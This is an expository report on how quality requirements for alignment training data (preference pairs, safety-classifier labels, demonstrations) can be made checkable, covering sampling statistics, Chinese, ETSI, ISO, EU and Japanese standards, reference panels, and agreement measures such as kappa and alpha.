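# Which Data Quality Standards for Alignment Training Sets Can Be Verified

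## The three kinds of data set and what it takes to check a requirement

Developers build a large language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. In post-training, developers use a much smaller amount of chosen data to shape the model's behavior, including how it answers questions, which requests it refuses and what tone it takes. An alignment training set is any data set used to shape behavior in this way, including data used to train the filters that developers place around a model. These sets mostly contain preference pairs, safety-classifier examples or fine-tuning demonstrations.

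Each item in an alignment training set carries a judgment made by a person or another model, and a model trained on the set learns the wrong judgments along with the right ones. Buyers, standards bodies and legislators have begun to demand that the data be accurate, representative and complete. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires the data behind high-risk systems to be as free of errors as possible. Whether an outsider can check that a data set meets such a requirement depends on the requirement's wording, the kind of data it covers and who supplied the labels.

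### One item of each kind

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking which response is better. Suppose the prompt asks for a two-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response explains the scattering of light in two sentences, the other takes five paragraphs, and the label marks the short one as better. The label only compares the two responses, so it can be right even if both are poor. According to *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026), the defining feature of preference data is that a pair does not specify a correct output.

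Developers use the pairs to train a preference model (also called a reward model), which gives any response a numerical score. The usual method, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, followed, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the scores so that this probability rises for the response that the label favours. If the scorer gives A 2.0 and B 0.5, A has an 82% chance of winning. By the same formula, a label favouring B then pushes on the scores about four and a half times as hard as a label favouring A (0.82 against 0.18). A wrong label on an easy pair is therefore worse than a wasted item, because it pushes the scores strongly in the wrong direction. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. Alternatively, the developer can skip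 the separate scorer and train the language model directly on the pairs.

A safety-classifier example is a text with a label for harmfulness. "Write a message from my bank asking my aunt to confirm her PIN" would carry the label "harmful". The classifier learns to reproduce such labels, then screens the main model's inputs or outputs. In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write out the label itself, using 450,437 prompts and 361,460 responses.

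A demonstration is a prompt together with a response to imitate. In *TACT* (2026), which concerns an automated English tutor, for example, the input is the lesson so far plus a profile of the learner, and the target is what the human teacher wrote next. Fine-tuning makes each successive word of the target more probable, given the words before it. Including a demonstration in the set implies that its response is fit to copy. An inspector can only accept or dispute that claim, because a demonstration has no separate label that could be wrong.

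### Who supplies the labels

Paid annotators still label much of the preference data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 40,476 pairs labeled by more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions, whom two vendors recruited and managed. Questions in science and engineering went to people with relevant degrees, and programming questions went to people who had worked as software engineers. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a six-point scale with "much better" at either end. They gave a short written reason for each judgment and were not allowed to use language models. A smaller set, MultiPref, mixes levels of expertise. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes four labels for each pair, two from people with a graduate degree in the field and two from ordinary crowd workers, out of a pool of 227. Some proposals would do without hired annotators. *Users as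 Annotators* (2025), for example, treats the choices of ordinary chatbot users as labels.

Human labelling costs far more than model labelling, though. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate about $1.30 in annotator labour for each human-labelled pair, against one or two cents for a pair that models write and label. For much of the data, people therefore see only a fraction of the items. At Skywork, Liu and colleagues had annotators verify a small "gold" set under a strict protocol, and language models labelled further pairs using the gold examples for reference. About one million pairs went through that stage. Models alone then labelled and filtered the rest of the 26 million pairs used in training.

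Human review can be narrow, as in the safety data set from Liu and colleagues at Ant Group. A language model relabelled 1.9 million items from existing collections. If its label matched the old one, the item entered the data set without expert review, even if both labels were wrong. If the labels differed, the model judged the item three more times, and experts reviewed it only if all three runs agreed on a new label. Items with split votes went into a class called "Borderline".

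For some pairs, nobody compares the responses. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI built 200,000 pairs by giving each prompt to a strong model and a much weaker one and marking the strong model's response as better. The label therefore records which model wrote each response, and it is still accurate about that when the weak model's response is better, even though it is wrong about quality. Anyone who requires "correct labels" needs to specify whether they must be correct about the source of each response or about its quality.

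The most recent arrangements may have no finished set of labels to inspect. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes collecting fresh labels every two weeks, on 200 to 300 prompts at a time, with five annotators for each pair. Those labels calibrate a judge model, which evaluates responses that the model in training has just produced. The model in training learns from the judge's verdicts, so a rule about the accuracy of the human labels would cover the calibration data but not the verdicts.

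### A fictional purchase

Take a fictional purchase, with numbers that stay fixed from here on. A developer buys three sets from a vendor:

- 50,000 preference pairs, which 200 annotators labelled, 250 each on average;
- 20,000 prompts for a safety classifier, of which 5%, or 1,000, are harmful;
- 10,000 fine-tuning demonstrations.

At the prices Banerjee and colleagues estimate, human labour on the pairs would cost about $65,000, while model-made pairs would cost about $500 to $1,000. A vendor who has promised human labels therefore has a financial reason to substitute model-made ones. For the safety prompts, someone could mark all 20,000 as harmless without reading them and be correct 95% of the time, but no classifier could learn anything from those labels.

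### Five conditions for a checkable requirement

A requirement is checkable if it is specific enough for competent inspectors to reach the same result, within a stated risk of error. It must specify the unit and population, a test that different inspectors would apply alike, a threshold, and the acceptable risks of a wrong verdict. The inspectors also need access to the data. A contract clause such as "labels shall be of high quality" is not checkable, because the vendor's inspector and the buyer's inspector could both work honestly and reach opposite verdicts, and nothing in the wording would settle who was right.

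The unit is the thing that an inspector counts as right or wrong. For safety data it might be a prompt, a response, or the two together, and the choice can greatly change the result. In the corpus behind *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), only 8.5% of prompts drew a harmful response from at least one of seven models. A single language model supplied those labels, so the exact figure deserves some caution. A set can have excellent labels for prompts and still be useless as evidence about exchanges. The population is the full collection of units to which the verdict applies, and the drafter has to say whether it is the set before or after cleaning. Wang and colleagues report very high consistency among their annotators, but they measured it after dropping outlying votes and removing pairs with large disagreements. That result fairly describes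 the set they released, but the same method would overstate the quality of a vendor's raw output.

Most loose requirements fail this test. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports what happened when annotators relabelled the prompts in WildGuardMix, a public safety data set also used to train Olmo 3. The new labels matched the originals on 72.5% of prompts, while 15.2% changed from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. If a requirement called for 95% correct labels, the original labels would fail when checked against the new ones, but would score 100% if they were themselves taken as correct. Sometimes the result depends on a single rule. The classifier in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) has a middle class for controversial content, which counts as unsafe in one mode and safe in another. The corresponding class makes up 5.5% of items in the Ant Group data, so the way it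 is counted could by itself decide whether the data meets a 5% limit on errors. Annotators will still disagree on some items after every rule is in place, and a requirement must also say how to handle those.

A threshold sets how many errors are too many, and the stated risks set how often the check may give the wrong answer. People often leave out both. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) supports its safety set with a hand check of 128 items, in which one reviewer agreed with every label and the other with all but one. This gives some reassurance, but if the 128 were a random draw from a large set with 1% of its labels wrong, the sample would contain no errors about 28% of the time. The check is therefore good enough for a coarse standard but not for a strict one. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, found that projects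 mostly choose such sample sizes without justification, and often too small. They recommend starting from the risks. The parties name an acceptable error rate, at which a batch should nearly always pass, and a higher rejectable rate, at which it should nearly always fail. They then name the producer's risk, which is the chance of rejecting a batch at the acceptable rate, and the consumer's risk, which is the chance of accepting one at the rejectable rate. Those four numbers, with the size of the batch, determine how many items to inspect and how many errors to tolerate.

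To run these checks, an inspector needs the whole data set, or at least the ability to sample from all of it, because a sample chosen by the vendor may not represent the rest. Even the whole set may lack useful information. According to *REALM* (2026), most fine-tuning pipelines merge annotators' labels by majority vote and discard the record of who gave which label. Without that record, nobody can trace a cluster of errors to one careless annotator.

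For the 50,000 pairs, a clause that meets all five conditions might read:

The vendor delivers the complete file of 50,000 pairs, with a code identifying each pair's annotator, and the parties record the file's checksum. The buyer's inspector then draws pairs at random. Three trained reviewers compare the two responses in each pair under the guideline in Annex A, without seeing the delivered label. If all three agree, a delivered label that differs from their choice is an error. If they disagree, the inspector excludes the pair and draws another. The inspector sets the sample size and the permitted number of errors in advance, so that a file with 4% errors has at most a 5% chance of failing and a file with 8% errors has at most a 5% chance of passing.

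The 4% and 8% rates are illustrative, and a buyer might well want others. The clause is also narrower than "high quality". It covers only pairs on which the reviewers agree, and a file whose prompts were all about cooking would pass. But two inspectors with comparably trained reviewers should seldom disagree about a file that is clearly good or clearly bad. Between 4% and 8%, the result depends partly on luck, which both sides know when they sign.

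### Four things a requirement can be about

The clause above concerns a property that an inspector estimates from a sample. Requirements can also concern a property that a computer calculates exactly on the whole set, a record that somebody carried out a step, or the behaviour of the model after training. The same worry about bad labels leads to quite different checks:

| What the requirement is about | Example from the purchase | How an inspector checks it |
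|---|---|---|
| A property of the whole set, computed exactly | The vendor has labelled 1,000 of the 20,000 safety prompts "harmful" | Count the labels |
| A property estimated from a sample | At most a stated share of those labels is wrong | Have reviewers judge a random draw |
| A record that a step took place | Each of the 200 annotators passed an entrance test | Read the test records |
| The behaviour of the trained model | A classifier trained on the prompts catches 90% of harmful prompts in a fixed test | Train it and run the test |

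Exact computation is the most attractive of these because it involves no sampling or opinion, but it is easy to overrate. A program can count exactly how many prompts are labeled "harmful", but determining how many are actually harmful takes human judgment. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic error-finding tool over five public sets, and the share of items flagged ranged from 1.44% to 47.77%. Anyone with the same software and settings could reproduce those numbers, but the flags mark only suspected errors, which no person confirmed. Klie and colleagues warn against using such tools to estimate an error rate, because the items they select are not a fair sample.

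Even a check that seems purely mechanical can depend on judgment. To keep test questions out of the training data, the *Olmo 3* team searched for shared runs of eight words or word fragments and removed material where at least half the runs in a test question also occurred in a training item. That rule is exact, but after manual inspection the team also chose, task by task, to ignore certain matches on stock phrases. An outsider would need both the rule and the list of exceptions to reproduce the result.

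When a property is estimated from a sample, how the sample was drawn determines what the estimate describes. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) reports that reviewers checked 4,500 instances from a set of images with requests and responses and found 94.3% correct. The sample contained 100 images from each of 15 harm categories, so the figure weights rare and common categories equally. It equals the share of correct items in the whole set only if the categories are equally large or equally accurate. The 4,500 instances come from 1,500 groups, each made up of an image, a request and a response, and errors within a group may well be correlated.

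Records are easy to inspect, and they work well for checking promises about process. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a stable team of 20 to 30 professional annotators who trained on the categories, completed trial work and passed an exam before they started. A buyer could demand the documents for each step and find them all in order. The documents would prove that the annotators had qualified, but not how carefully they worked afterwards.

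Most people care in the end about how the trained model behaves, but testing behaviour is not a reliable check on the data, because behaviour depends on much besides the labels. Banerjee and colleagues trained one model on growing amounts of the same human-labelled summarisation data. A judge model rated its summaries above the reference summaries in 41% of comparisons before training, in 20% after 230 examples, and in 52% after 10,000. A buyer who relied on this test would have rejected the small batch and accepted the large one, though both came from the same source. A poor result may still be a good reason to look at the data. The same researchers found that preferences inferred from Reddit scores left every model they tried worse than before training, and that set also has the most flags in the count by Pan and colleagues. But Banerjee and colleagues offer several explanations, including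 that forum comments do not resemble an assistant's answers, and a buyer would have to inspect the labels to distinguish the vendor's mistakes from their own poor choice of material.

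## What existing standards ask of training data, and which of it is a number

Several standards bodies have tried to define data quality in terms an inspector can measure. China has gone furthest, with three national standards that took effect on November 1, 2025 and set sample sizes, pass rates and rules for rejecting a batch. But most of their numbers limit harmful text, and very few concern wrong labels. A European technical report gives a formula for label accuracy but no threshold or sample size. Someone drafting a requirement can borrow from both, but will have to supply whichever of the five conditions is missing.

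### China's limits on harmful content

The main standard is GB/T 45654-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It covers generative AI services for the public, particularly those able to shape public opinion, and supports their registration and testing. Its first numerical limit is 5% "illegal and unhealthy" content per data source, which can be a domain name, a data provider or an open-source data set. The developer must check a random sample from each source before collecting data, and must not collect from a source over the limit. The developer repeats the check after collection and must not train on data from any source that exceeds the limit.

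In the fictional purchase, the vendor is a data provider, so the 5% limit would apply to all 80,000 items together. The rule sets a population and a threshold but no sample size, so the developer could check 20 items or 2,000. If 8% of a source is bad, about half of 20-item samples will contain at most one bad item and pass, while a 2,000-item sample will almost never pass. The developer can also choose between manual checks, keyword searches and classifiers, which may not agree.

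Under the assessment method in the standard's Appendix B, an outside inspector checks the 5% limit using the developer's own assessment records, without recounting the data. The inspector samples at least 10% of those records, reads the percentage in each, and checks what the developer did about sources above 5%. A developer who examined only 20 items and wrote down the result would have the required records.

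Two further tests in the same appendix come closer to a checkable requirement, and the data must pass both. For each type of data, such as text or images, the inspector judges at least 4,000 randomly drawn items by hand, and at least 96% must pass. The inspector also runs keyword searches or classifiers over at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% must pass.

The manual test has a population, a threshold and a minimum sample size. These determine the risks of a wrong verdict, which the standard does not state. For example, a set with exactly 4% bad items would pass about half the time. The unit is less clear, because an "item" could be a long web page or a single question and answer.

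The technical test's 98% requirement is weaker than it looks. Whoever prepares the assessment builds a list of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it at least weekly, so the same data can score differently at two companies, or at one company a week later. The standard sets no minimum accuracy for the classifiers. It also lets developers filter the data with keywords and classifiers before the test. A developer who deletes everything a classifier flags, then runs the same classifier as the test, will score 100% even if the classifier missed harmful text. To find that text, the inspector needs a tool that the developer did not use for filtering.

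Both tests also depend on deciding what counts as bad. Appendix A of the standard lists 31 types of risk, 29 of which count as illegal or unhealthy content. Some are fairly concrete, such as using someone's likeness without permission. Others, such as harming the national image or violating business ethics, require much more judgment, and four of the lists end with a catch-all entry. The manual test allows at most 4% of items to fail, so two inspectors who differ on a few percent of items can easily reach opposite verdicts. The old and new labels for the WildGuardMix prompts differed by far more than a few percent.

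It is also unclear whether these tests are binding. Appendix B is marked "for reference", and the main text requires only that developers filter all their training data, without giving a pass rate. The standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that its stricter measures are enforceable, given the fierce competition and rapid model releases in China's AI industry. Their doubt is reasonable, but they cite no evidence of whether the measures have been enforced.

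### What the limits do to alignment data

The 4,000-item test treats all of a developer's text, including the pretraining data, as one population. If that text amounts to 100 million items, a random draw of 4,000 will include about three of the 80,000 purchased items. All of the vendor's items could be bad without affecting the result.

A companion standard, GB/T 45652-2025, mostly closes this gap. This standard, *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), applies the same manual and technical tests to fine-tuning data, a term it uses to include data for aligning a model. It also puts the tests in the main text instead of a reference appendix.

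Even within the purchase, the result depends on which population the inspector tests. The safety file contains 20,000 items, of which 1,000 are harmful prompts. If the inspector counts those prompts as bad content and tests that file alone, about 95% of items will pass and the file will nearly always miss the 96% mark. If the inspector pools all three files, the same prompts make up 1.25% of 80,000 items and the data pass easily. Neither result is much use to the buyer, because the buyer needs those prompts in the file.

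GB/T 45652 has a second, much stricter test for fine-tuning data. After the developer has filtered the data, the inspector draws at least "10% or 1,000 items" and should find no known risk content. The standard does not explain how this fits with the 4% allowance, or who must know of the content. The two permitted sample sizes also differ greatly in how likely they are to catch bad items. If 80 of the 80,000 items are bad, a sample of 1,000 misses all of them about 37% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for a 10% sample of 8,000.

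A ban on risk content is also awkward for preference pairs. The third standard, GB/T 45674-2025, *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), explicitly covers preference data and requires the preferred response in a safety pair to be free of risk content. In one of its examples, the prompt asks for pirated software, the preferred response refuses, and the rejected response offers download addresses. Read literally, GB/T 45652 would keep that rejected response out of the training data, while GB/T 45674 presents the pair as a good example of annotation. A contract can avoid the conflict by applying the limit on risk content only to preferred responses and demonstrations.

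The clearest numerical requirement in the three standards is a minimum number of sources. GB/T 45652 requires at least two sources for each type of data, including text in any one language, and each source must supply at least 1% of that type. If the vendor's 80,000 items were the buyer's only fine-tuning data in English, the buyer would need at least 809 more from another source. Inspectors who agreed on what counts as a source would get the same result. But the rule doesn't set a quality standard for the extra 809 items.

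None of these tests would catch wrong preference labels on ordinary topics. A vendor could reverse the label on every pair about cooking or travel, and the file would still score 100% on harmful content.

### Rules for the annotation itself

The Chinese standards separate functional annotation, which teaches a model to do tasks, from safety annotation, which makes its responses safer. GB/T 45654 requires a manual spot check of every batch of functional annotation. If the check finds inaccurate content, the batch must be annotated again, and if it finds illegal or unhealthy content, the batch is void. The standard doesn't specify a sample size or an acceptable error rate.

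The wording of GB/T 45674 does not settle whether a single inaccurate item is enough to send a batch back. If it is, a batch with errors is more likely to pass when fewer items are checked. When 4% of a large batch is wrong, a check of five items finds no errors about 82% of the time, compared with 13% for a check of 50. On a looser reading, annotators redo only the inaccurate items that the check finds, so the check never rejects a batch for inaccuracy.

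GB/T 45674 lists accuracy, usefulness, timeliness, logic and readability as qualities checkers should look for in a response. It also warns against forced answers to unanswerable questions and against an unrequested personal style. This guidance is useful for inspecting demonstrations but less so for preference pairs, because apart from a general demand for accuracy, it includes no test of whether the response labeled as preferred is the better one. In its example of an ordinary pair, a user planning a trip to Beijing asks about the city. The preferred response describes Beijing, and the rejected one recommends going to Nanjing instead. Annotators could label that pair without a standard, and the guidance does not cover pairs in which both responses are decent.

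Safety annotation has stricter requirements. At least one reviewer must approve every item, and under both GB/T 45654 and GB/T 45674 that reviewer cannot be the person who annotated it. An inspector can check this exactly by looking for an approval record for each item. It is doubtful that the rule covers the 20,000 classifier prompts, since both standards define safety annotation as data for making a generative model's own responses safer, and these prompts train a separate filter. A buyer who wants these prompts reviewed the same way should require it in the contract.

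GB/T 45674 then voids a batch if the number of safety items that fail verification exceeds 5% of "the total" safety annotation. Suppose the vendor delivers the 20,000 prompts in batches of 1,000. If the total means the batch, 51 failures void it. If it means all the safety data, a batch would need 1,001 failures, more than the number of items in it. The standard also allows verifying only a random sample but doesn't adjust the formula, so a sample smaller than 5% of the total could never contain enough failures to void the batch. Replacing "the total" with "the items verified in that batch" would fix both problems, although the contract would still need to set a sample size.

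The same standard recommends at least 200 safety items for each type of risk, and a safety share of at least 3% of all annotated data. The 2024 draft, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), set the share at 30% of fine-tuning annotation. If the classifier prompts count as safety data, the safety share of the purchase is 25%, well above the final standard's 3% but below the draft's 30%. The 1,000 harmful prompts, however, could supply 200 examples for only five of the 31 risks. Neither recommendation is very binding. The assessment method tells inspectors to look up the safety share, but its expected results include no minimum.

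Some of the record-keeping rules are more useful than these numbers. GB/T 45674 requires a log of each correction, showing who made the original annotation, who changed it, both versions and both times. An inspector could use that log to see whether a few annotators account for most of the corrections. GB/T 45654 bars developers from using purchased data unless the vendor gives commitments about the data's source, quality and safety, with supporting material. The standard does not specify what the vendor has to commit to, so a bare promise of "high quality" might be enough.

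The least measurable rule in the set is in GB/T 45652, which requires developers to align models with data that conform to "human values or ethics" but defines neither term. Under the standard's assessment method, inspectors check that the developer's policy contains this requirement and that the usage records explain how the developer chose the alignment data. They do not have to judge the data itself.

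### Formulas without thresholds

A formula for label accuracy appears in TR 104 180, a technical report from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. ETSI's *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026) defines 18 measures, and the one for labels is simple:

$$\text{label accuracy rate} = \frac{\text{labels that match the gold standard}}{\text{labels assessed}} \times 100\%$$

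The gold standard is a set of labels that experts have validated. The worked example has ten labelled objects in images for self-driving cars. A label is correct if it names the right class and the box drawn around the object overlaps the expert's box by at least 0.9, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Two labels name the wrong class and one box scores 0.88, so seven are correct and the result is 70%.

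That 70% is exact for those ten labels but a poor guide to any larger set. If they were a random sample, the 95% interval for the share of correct labels would run from about 35% to 93%, too wide to tell a bad data set from a decent one. With 700 correct out of 1,000, the interval would shrink to about 67% to 73%. ETSI's formula comes with no interval or minimum sample size. The score also depends on the rule for a match. With an overlap limit of 0.85 instead of 0.9, the same ten labels would score 80%. Preference pairs have no overlap to measure, so the score depends on how the experts arrive at their gold labels, and the formula takes those labels as given.

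In the report's case study, a perfect score came from a very narrow check. ETSI applied the label measure to a public set of 32,561 records from the 1994 US census, each labelled by whether the person earned more than $50,000. Without gold labels for these people, ETSI picked the 153 records with capital gains above $50,000, confirmed that all of them had the high-income label, and reported 100%. This shows only that two fields agree in those records, which make up less than 0.5% of the set and were chosen because the answer was obvious. If the 153 had been a random sample checked against the truth, finding no errors would have supported an error rate below about 2%. ETSI acknowledges that true accuracy for such data is often impossible to calculate without an outside source such as tax records.

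Several of the other measures can be calculated without outside ground truth. In the same census data, 4,262 of 455,854 fields were empty, so completeness was 99.1%. Any inspector with the file would get the same figure. ETSI recommends turning the definitions into a binding specification and developing standard test procedures for them. For now, it describes the measures as a way for data owners to verify and report on their own data.

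The main international standard also leaves the parties a lot to decide. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), known as ISO/IEC 5259-2, lists 23 characteristics of data quality, including accuracy, completeness, balance, diversity, relevance, representativeness and auditability. It provides a quality model, measures and guidance on reporting for organizations that want to achieve "their data quality objectives". Users may extend or modify the model, so two companies could both follow the standard and measure different things. A contract that calls for data "in accordance with ISO/IEC 5259-2" is therefore checkable only if it also specifies the measure and the value that the data must reach.

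### The European draft and the Japanese guidebook

The European Union is preparing a more specific standard, prEN 18284, to add technical detail to Article 10 of the AI Act, which governs data for high-risk systems. DIN, Germany's standards institute, says on its project page, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the standard defines metrics and a methodology for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. Davenport (2025), convenor of the working group responsible for the standard, outlined the June 2025 draft in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. That draft had one chapter on raw data and another on annotations, which included sections on poisoned labels and reducing bias. Treating raw data and annotations separately would suit alignment data, where labels can be wrong even when the text is faultless.

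The standard is not finished. Work began in September 2024, DIN lists the document number as "planned", and StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI (prEN 18284)* lists it as a draft. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reported significant delays to the AI Act standards, which European Commission representatives blamed largely on a shortage of technical expertise. The Commission also planned to assess each requested draft before its public enquiry, when national bodies comment and vote.

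Even drafts that reach that stage can stall. A sister standard on quality management, prEN 18286, failed to win the required approval in an enquiry that closed in January 2026, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026). A contract that uses prEN 18284 now is therefore safer if it copies out the relevant metric rather than only citing the clause, which may change.

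The *Data Quality Management Guidebook* (2026) from Japan's AI Safety Institute takes a looser approach. It is not binding, creates no new standard and does not guarantee compliance with any existing one. It ties the required quality to the purpose of the data, and calls for particular care over provenance, representativeness, bias and auditability in high-risk uses. One of its principles is "don't pursue perfection", because errors will occur and higher quality usually costs more. This is sensible advice, and it supports setting an acceptable error rate above zero. But an inspector can't test whether data is "fit for purpose" until the parties have written down the purpose and chosen a numerical threshold.

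### The requirements sorted by type of check

The table sorts the main requirements by what an inspector would have to do. The 5% limit per source is listed as a record because GB/T 45654 has inspectors verify it by checking records.

| Type of check | Requirement | Source | What a drafter still has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact count | At least two sources per data type, each supplying at least 1% | GB/T 45652 | A definition of separate sources |
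| Exact count | Share of fields that are not empty | ETSI | A list of required fields and a threshold |
| Exact count | Safety data make up at least 3% of annotated data (recommended) | GB/T 45674 | Binding wording, and a rule on whether classifier data count |
| Sampled estimate | At least 96% of 4,000 or more items pass a manual check | GB/T 45654, GB/T 45652 | The unit, the judging rules and the accepted risks of error |
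| Sampled estimate | At least 98% pass a technical check of 10% or more of the data | GB/T 45654, GB/T 45652 | A fixed tool that the developer did not filter with |
| Sampled estimate | Spot check of each batch of functional annotation | GB/T 45654, GB/T 45674 | A sample size and an error threshold |
| Sampled estimate | At most 5% of safety items fail verification | GB/T 45674 | The denominator and a sample size |
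| Sampled estimate | Share of labels that match a gold standard | ETSI | A way to produce the gold labels, a sample size and a threshold |
| Record | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy content per source | GB/T 45654 | A sample size, and a recount by the inspector |
| Record | A second person approved every safety annotation | GB/T 45654, GB/T 45674 | A rule on whether classifier data count |
| Record | A log of every correction | GB/T 45674 | The same log for items that nobody corrected |
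| Undefined judgment | Alignment data conform to human values or ethics | GB/T 45652 | A written guideline that reviewers can apply |
| Undefined judgment | Data are fit for purpose | Japan AISI | The purpose, a test and a threshold |

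## Deciding what counts as a wrong label

Nobody can call a label wrong without comparing it with another judgment, and the error rate depends heavily on how the inspector obtains that judgment. Suppose an inspector draws 1,000 of the 50,000 purchased preference pairs, and three reviewers each pick the better response. They agree on 700 pairs and split two to one on 300. The delivered label contradicts all three reviewers on 28 of the 700, and on the split pairs it matches the majority half the time. These votes support at least three error rates:

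| Counting rule | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority on every pair | 178 of 1,000 | 17.8% |
| Count only the unanimous pairs | 28 of 700 | 4.0% |
| Treat every split pair as correctly labelled | 28 of 1,000 | 2.8% |

All three calculations are correct. A vendor who promised at most 5% errors fails if the inspector follows the majority and passes under the other two rules, so the parties need to choose the rule before anyone votes.

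### Operational definitions

Manufacturers faced this problem too. Shewhart (1939), in *Statistical Method from the Viewpoint of Quality Control*, showed how vague a plain instruction can be. An experimenter measuring the surface tension of a liquid has to keep the equipment free from grease. To some people that means clean enough to eat from, while a physicist may bake the equipment in a vacuum. Shewhart thought such an instruction could never be made completely definite, so he required only that a verifiable statement about quality specify the ways of measuring it, the number of measurements, the quantity to calculate from them, and the range in which that quantity must fall.

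W. Edwards Deming, as quoted by the Deming Institute, defined an operational definition as "a procedure agreed upon for translation of a concept into measurement of some kind". For a contract, the important words are "agreed upon", because the procedure doesn't have to establish which response is truly better as long as both sides accept its result. The label it gives an item is the reference verdict, and a delivered label is wrong if it differs from that verdict.

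### Setting up the reference panel

The choice of reviewers can change which labels are judged wrong. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares labels from crowd workers and language models with those of the original human coders for 14 papers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement with the original coders was 0.33 for the models and 0.20 for the crowd workers. Neither figure is high, and a vendor could look better or worse depending on which group reviewed its labels. A contract should therefore state the reviewers' qualifications. Whose values the reviewers should represent is a separate question of coverage.

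Adding reviewers also changes the result. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), single labellers agreed with the researchers on 72% of comparisons, while the majority of three labellers agreed with them on 77%. If the verdict must be unanimous, a larger panel is also less likely to reach one by chance. Three people tossing coins all get the same result a quarter of the time, and five people do so a sixteenth of the time.

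The difference matters if many pairs are toss-ups. Suppose 400 of 1,000 pairs are toss-ups and every reviewer gets the other 600 right. Three reviewers who must choose a side will all agree by chance on about 100 of the 400, and about 50 of those verdicts will contradict the delivered label. The vendor would have an apparent error rate of 7% on the unanimous pairs even if it made no real mistakes. With five reviewers, the apparent rate would be 2%. Letting reviewers answer "about equal" should reduce the problem further, because they would no longer have to guess.

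The contract then needs a rule for ties. Wang and colleagues let annotators mark that neither response was valid, and dropped a pair if even one annotator did so. If the averaged preference rounded to zero, they kept the pair in the published data but did not train on it. *Learning to summarize* leaves out comparisons in which either side was indifferent. Such exclusions are sensible, but they make the remaining labels look more consistent. If a file allows only the labels "A" and "B", the simplest rule is to set aside pairs that the panel calls a tie, since neither label could be correct for them.

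A guideline defines "better" for the reviewers. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that annotators agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave a single overall preference, but 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. The improvement is unsurprising, because annotators giving an overall preference must each decide how much weight to give safety. But a guideline can also produce agreement by using the wrong criterion. Reviewers told always to prefer the shorter response would hardly ever disagree, and their verdicts would be useless to most buyers. The panel should use the same guideline as the vendor's annotators, or the vendor will fail for breaking rules its annotators never saw.

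Finally, reviewers should work without seeing the delivered label or each other's votes, since either might sway them. *Learning to summarize* reports that its researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. Discussion can correct an oversight, but it can also let the most confident person win. An inspector who wants discussion can hold it after recording the independent votes.

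### Kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is hard to interpret because people sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when there are two reviewers:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each annotator kept the same overall mix of answers but gave them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

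Suppose two reviewers judge 100 pairs. Both choose A on 40 pairs and both choose B on 35, so $p_o$ is 0.75. On 15 pairs only the first reviewer chooses A, and on 10 only the second does. The first therefore chooses A 55 times and the second 50 times. By chance they would agree on $0.55 \times 0.50 + 0.45 \times 0.50 = 0.50$ of the pairs, so kappa is $(0.75-0.50)/(1-0.50) = 0.50$, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

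Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators and with many kinds of scale, as *MentalMARBERT* (2026) explains. It compares the observed disagreement, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For the same 100 pairs, $D_e$ is the probability that two votes drawn from the pool of all 200 differ. The pool holds 105 As and 95 Bs, so $D_e = 2 \times 105 \times 95/(200 \times 199) = 0.501$. The reviewers disagreed on 25% of the pairs, so alpha is $1-0.25/0.501$, again about 0.50. For graded answers such as "slightly better" and "much better", alpha and a weighted form of kappa can give more weight to large disagreements than to small ones.

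Both measures give odd results when one answer is rare. Suppose two reviewers each mark 50 of 1,000 safety prompts as harmful, but only 10 prompts are marked by both. They still agree on 920 prompts, or 92%. But two people who each picked 50 prompts at random would agree on $0.05^2+0.95^2=0.905$ of them, so kappa is $(0.92-0.905)/(1-0.905)$, or about 0.16. The low kappa is a useful warning here, because each reviewer confirmed only a fifth of the other's harmful labels.

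A low kappa sometimes reveals very little. *PairPref* (2026) describes a check in which one annotator accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was 0. On another question in the same study, 97.75% agreement gave a kappa of −0.010. With so few exceptions, nobody can tell whether the annotators would recognise a bad item.

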